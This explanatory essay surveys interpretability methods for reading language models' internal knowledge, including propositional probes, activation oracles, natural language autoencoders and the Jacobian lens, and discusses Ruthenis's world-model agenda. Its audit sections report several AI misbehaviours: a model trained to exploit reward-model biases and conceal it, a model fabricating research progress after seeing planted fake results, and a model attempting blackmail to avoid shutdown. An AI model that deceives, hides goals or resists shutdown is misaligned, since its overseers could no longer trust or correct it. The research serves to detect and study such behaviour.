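The test also provides very little evidence about small groups of entries. If 100 of the million describe how the system could deceive its developers, the sample has only a 3% chance of including any of them, so a decoder that got exactly those 100 wrong would pass 97% of the time. Checking them specifically would require finding them first, which takes a decoder that reads them correctly.

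### The steps of such a reading

To read a world-model this way, someone would have to find the store, learn its encoding, name the concepts, follow the links between them, and check the result by editing. Researchers have started work on each step.

| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Find the store | Probes and interventions that locate a board state in networks trained on one game | A single store in a language model; the evidence so far suggests many separate entries |
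| Learn the encoding | Probes for numbers that work at most layers; the Jacobian lens for word-linked concepts | A rule for the content outside these formats |
| Name the concepts | Vocabulary words, labels for sparse autoencoder features, and decoders that write English | A way to tell true descriptions from plausible ones |
| Follow the links | Probes that read out whole propositions | Links beyond a short, fixed list of relations |
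| Check by editing | Swaps of lens vectors and edits to English descriptions | Edits that work reliably and carry over to related facts |

All the decoders below read activations, not weights, so they can show an entry only when an input retrieves it. A computer could run enough inputs to read a million entries, but nobody has a list of inputs for knowledge that people don't know to ask about. Jang and colleagues also found that a small change of wording can prevent a stored fact from being retrieved.

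### Probes that read out propositions

The decoder closest to Ruthenis's picture of reusable codes works on short texts about people. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used probes to turn the activations of a 13-billion-parameter model into lists of statements. When the model reads "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", the probes produce LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

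The probes first identify the words. Feng and colleagues computed a direction for each name, country, food and occupation on a fixed list by averaging the activations that represent it and subtracting the average for its category. At each token, the probe outputs the word whose direction best matches the activation, or nothing if every match is weak.

The probes then work out who goes with which country. Earlier work had found that the activation at a name or a country is roughly the sum of a part for the word and a part that marks which pair it belongs to:

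$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_0, \qquad Z_{\text{Laos}} = f'(\text{Laos}) + b'_0$$

To find the directions that carry these marks, Feng and colleagues moved the marks of both pairs to their midpoint. The model then had to guess between Laos and Peru, so it gave the right country a probability of 0.5. They measured how this probability, F(x, y), changed when they added a vector x to the name and a vector y to the country. The matrix of second derivatives ∇ₓ∇ᵧF shows which pairs of directions restore the link only when both are present. Its strongest 50 directions, out of 5,120, were enough to swap two people's countries without changing the words.

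With 60 names and 60 countries, there are 3,600 possible statements about who lives where. Because these statements share a common format, the method needs only 120 word directions and one shared set of linking directions.

Feng and colleagues fitted the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations, each containing six facts about two people. The scores below are Jaccard indices between the decoded and true lists of statements. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model directly.

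| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Stories, after an instruction to always answer the opposite | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations, after training to give wrong answers in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

In the last two rows, the model gave wrong answers while its activations still held most of the facts. This is good evidence that a description of the text can exist separately from the model's answers about it. However, the probes got all six facts right for only 55% of the stories and 26% of the translations. When a text had three people, the measure of who goes with what no longer clearly separated the second person from the third.

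The method also depends on a closed list of four categories and three relations. Extending it to everything a model knows would require a list of all the model's concepts and relations, which is much of what a reader of the model hopes to find.

### Asking another model

A language model can do the reading without a fixed list. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave a copy of the model under study extra training to answer plain-English questions about the original's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. Near the start of the network, the method adds an activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

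$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so the oracle receives only its direction.

The oracle trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the tokens that the activations came from. Training took ten hours on one GPU for a model with 8 billion parameters.

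In the main tests, the oracle had to report information that did not appear in the text. For one test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models, each trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

Another test comes closer to reading stored knowledge. The researchers trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, including their favourite foods and sports, and then gave the models only the sentence "My name is" with one of the names. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions about these facts correctly, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models could answer more than 80% of such questions when asked directly, so their oracles recovered only a small part of what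 the weights contained. Some of the missing facts may never have been present in the activations when the model saw only a name.

The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, yet they could also read activations from the versions with new knowledge. This agrees with Belrose and colleagues' finding that a translator fitted to one model largely works on models fine-tuned from it.

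Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrong, and that they answer even when their confidence is low because they weren't trained to express doubt. A correct answer can also be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words, so an oracle that reports nothing may have missed a concept that is there.

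### Translating activations into English and back

An oracle answers only the questions people think to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Anthropic, introduces a system that needs no question. It has two parts, both copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of English, z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, turns z back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this as replacing the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder with ordinary English.

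Training makes the reconstruction as close to h as possible. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where AR is the reconstructor and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which samples several descriptions and makes the ones that reconstruct well more likely.

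This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

With this method, two networks learn the format and people see only the translation, so nobody learns it in the sense Ruthenis had in mind. The method still offers some evidence about the format. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a verbaliser on layer 24 of a small Qwen model and then gave it activations from other layers. For six secret words, it named the word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it had trained on. A decoder trained on one layer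 can therefore read others, which is consistent with layers sharing much of their format. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that these systems work on lightly retrained versions of a model with little loss.

Researchers have used the descriptions to find things they could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, and the descriptions mentioned the other language well before the answer began. The team then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

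Editing a description can also change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 had to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break contained "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" and related words with "mouse" and words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending its line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

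The strongest test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. AI agents had to find the cause of its odd behaviour. Agents with a natural language autoencoder trained only on generic text could find the cause without seeing the model's training data, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. Agents with sparse autoencoders did not reliably do better than agents without them.

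Here, reading stored knowledge through activations depended on the layer. The output of an autoencoder at a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the reward models behind them. The autoencoder also did not help the agents find significantly more of the individual biases.

Bazzani and Mossing found that the descriptions can contain information that a model can't report. They asked the small Qwen model when a passage of prose was written, or what the writer's native language was. For almost every way of phrasing the question, it answered better from descriptions of its own activations than from the passage. Some of the gain may come from the verbaliser, which is a language model and can draw its own inferences.

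### Plausible text without support

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the claims from Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of those about people and things in the text and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

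False claims can survive training because the reconstructor needs only text that it can turn back into the right activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how far this goes by training a system for a 7-billion-parameter model with a warm start on false descriptions written by Claude. A second system was trained in the normal way.

| Warm start | FVE at the end | Accurate claims before reinforcement learning | Accurate claims at the end |
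|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The system whose descriptions were almost entirely false reconstructed activations nearly as well as the other system. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions quoted the last word of the text correctly. A system trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

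Reinforcement learning does remove useless material. When Claude ended every description with a demand to destroy Carthage, the demand disappeared within 100 training steps. The experiments used a small model and little data, and Anthropic's system was much more accurate despite a lower FVE of 0.61. The comparison still shows that good reconstruction is not evidence that a description is true.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, attributes the problem to the training objective, which doesn't require descriptions to rule anything out. He tested a released system with its own reconstructor, which should favour the system. The reconstructor matched each description to its own activation rather than to one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when it compared a description with a copy containing one inserted false claim, it scored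 the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hard to distinguish from guessing. Rewording the descriptions hardly affected the reconstruction, so the system's two parts had not developed a private code.

Someone reading a world-model needs individual claims, because a description that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris changes one claim and keeps the same theme. The false claims in Denamganaï's work were also about the conversation, so anyone can check them against the transcript, but no transcript would settle a claim about what the model plans or believes.

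Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions considerably more accurate by rewarding verifiably true claims during a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that during ordinary training, scores for identifying the model's method on maths problems rose early and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. They cite a finding that natural language autoencoders were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

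The verbaliser is also limited by how much text it generates, about 500 tokens per activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A million activations would produce 500 million tokens of English, and people would need another model to sort through them.

### Audits with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens only lists words, so its output can't contain a paragraph of false detail. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how Anthropic researchers used it to audit Claude models. In one audit, an AI agent told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, and Claude chose recent interpretability research. The agent returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models.

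Opus 4.5 didn't mention these results in its answer and made up research progress instead. As it read them, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". An injection is an instruction or false text planted in a model's input to manipulate it, so the model had apparently recognised that the results were planted. When the user asked whether it had seen them, the lens showed "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure".

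In that case the reading is the only evidence, but in another test Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as well as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model's hidden recognition that the situation was fictional had therefore been one reason it did not attempt blackmail, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

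The lens also revealed trained-in goals on unrelated prompts. In a model with the same kind of hidden goal as the altered Haiku 3.5, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for a question like 17 times 23. Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the goal, or in the altered model when read with the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that this method might miss some scheming, because a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space, as the character count did in their line-break experiment. The lens also shows only separate words, so they had to infer from the context that "fake" referred to the search results.

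### What Ruthenis would do with a readable world-model

Ruthenis argues that a readable and editable world-model would be enough to align an AI system with its developers' intentions, even if its plans and heuristics stayed opaque. He wants to solve the problem that people care about abstract things, such as others' wellbeing, while training rewards measurable signals, such as a rater's approval. If developers could find the concepts for these things inside the system, they could write the training objective in terms of them.

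The concept could be the process by which people work out their values, or corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction. "Human values" may be too incoherent to have a single representation. Another option is to control how the system translates orders into its own concepts, so that it carries them out as the speaker meant them.

Reading the world-model would also show information that a system has but doesn't report. A more drastic option is to keep only the world-model and train a new policy, the part that chooses actions, on it. Goals that the old policy had picked up would not carry over. Developers might also write the planning procedure by hand, or leave the model without any policy and study it for new knowledge.

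These uses need different levels of accuracy. An auditor who sees "fake" in the lens can investigate further, so a false alarm only wastes time. Training a policy towards a decoded concept is much riskier, because training also rewards the policy when the decoder detects the concept by mistake. The policy could learn to seek out those mistakes, so a 1% error rate on random entries would offer little protection.

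Some concepts may have no human name. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends readings from single tokens to phrases by scoring candidate phrases against an activation, but this method can't find a concept that isn't among the candidates. Decoders that write free text can describe a nameless concept in several words, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that some information can't be put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger planted in training may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it.

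Some of a network's knowledge may lie outside the common format, just as most of an activation lies outside the J-space. If a system's skill at deceiving people consisted of ad hoc heuristics, someone could read its concepts perfectly and still miss the skill.

In a 2025 essay, Neel Nanda wrote more generally that he didn't expect current approaches, including interpretability, to provide highly reliable ways of checking whether a superintelligent system is safe. He still considers interpretability worth pursuing as one of several layers of defence. The 300-entry test illustrates the reliability problem, since even a perfect result wouldn't rule out a few fatal mistakes.

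### Building a readable world-model instead

In *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (September 2025), Ruthenis writes that neural networks may well contain neat structures, but that people don't know how to decode them. He proposes to avoid this problem by choosing a language people already know, such as Python, and having a process compress a large and varied body of data into the shortest possible description in that language.

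A short description has to capture regularities. The squares of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 take more than 5,500 digits to write out, but a line of Python with about 35 characters prints them all and contains the rule. On a larger scale, Ruthenis expects the shortest description of a world-model to store what many things have in common only once, at a higher level, which would give it a hierarchy that people could navigate.

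Python may be a poor language for describing the world, in which case the process would first define a better one. Ruthenis argues that the shortest definition would be a chain of simple steps starting from Python, which a person could follow. An opaque definition, such as a neural network, would be longer because it would have to include every parameter. A million parameters of 16 bits each would add two million bytes.

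With enough data, however, a network could save more than two million bytes, and the shortest description would then include it. Ruthenis rules this out by assuming that the world divides into levels, so that the parts of a system are independent given its overall state. His evidence is that people understand economies and organisms by breaking them into parts, although they can hold only a few things in mind at once. This shows that much of the world can be described this way, but not that the shortest description of everything has this form.

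Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models mostly failed, which Ruthenis attributes to the difficulty of searching through symbolic structures. His proposal requires only the output to be symbolic, so the process that finds it could work in some other way. He divides the problem into three parts:

| Part | What it involves | Status in September 2025, according to Ruthenis |
|---|---|---|
| Learning abstractions | Finding the higher-level object that a set of low-level variables makes up, such as a cell from its molecules | Well-developed theory |
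| Recognising them again | Noticing a known object when different variables make it up, as when an object moves across the field of view | Understood conceptually but not formalised |
| Assembling data | Dividing raw data into sets of examples of the same structure | Only preliminary ideas |

The first two parts depend on each other. Learning an abstraction requires many examples of it, and picking out those examples requires some knowledge of the abstraction. The third part is meant to resolve this circular dependency, and it has seen the least progress.

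Ruthenis's optimistic estimate was three to five years, and he offered small payments to anyone who found a serious flaw. He also warned that a process powerful enough to produce such a world-model might develop goals of its own, and said he might scale the project back if this proved harder to prevent than he expected.
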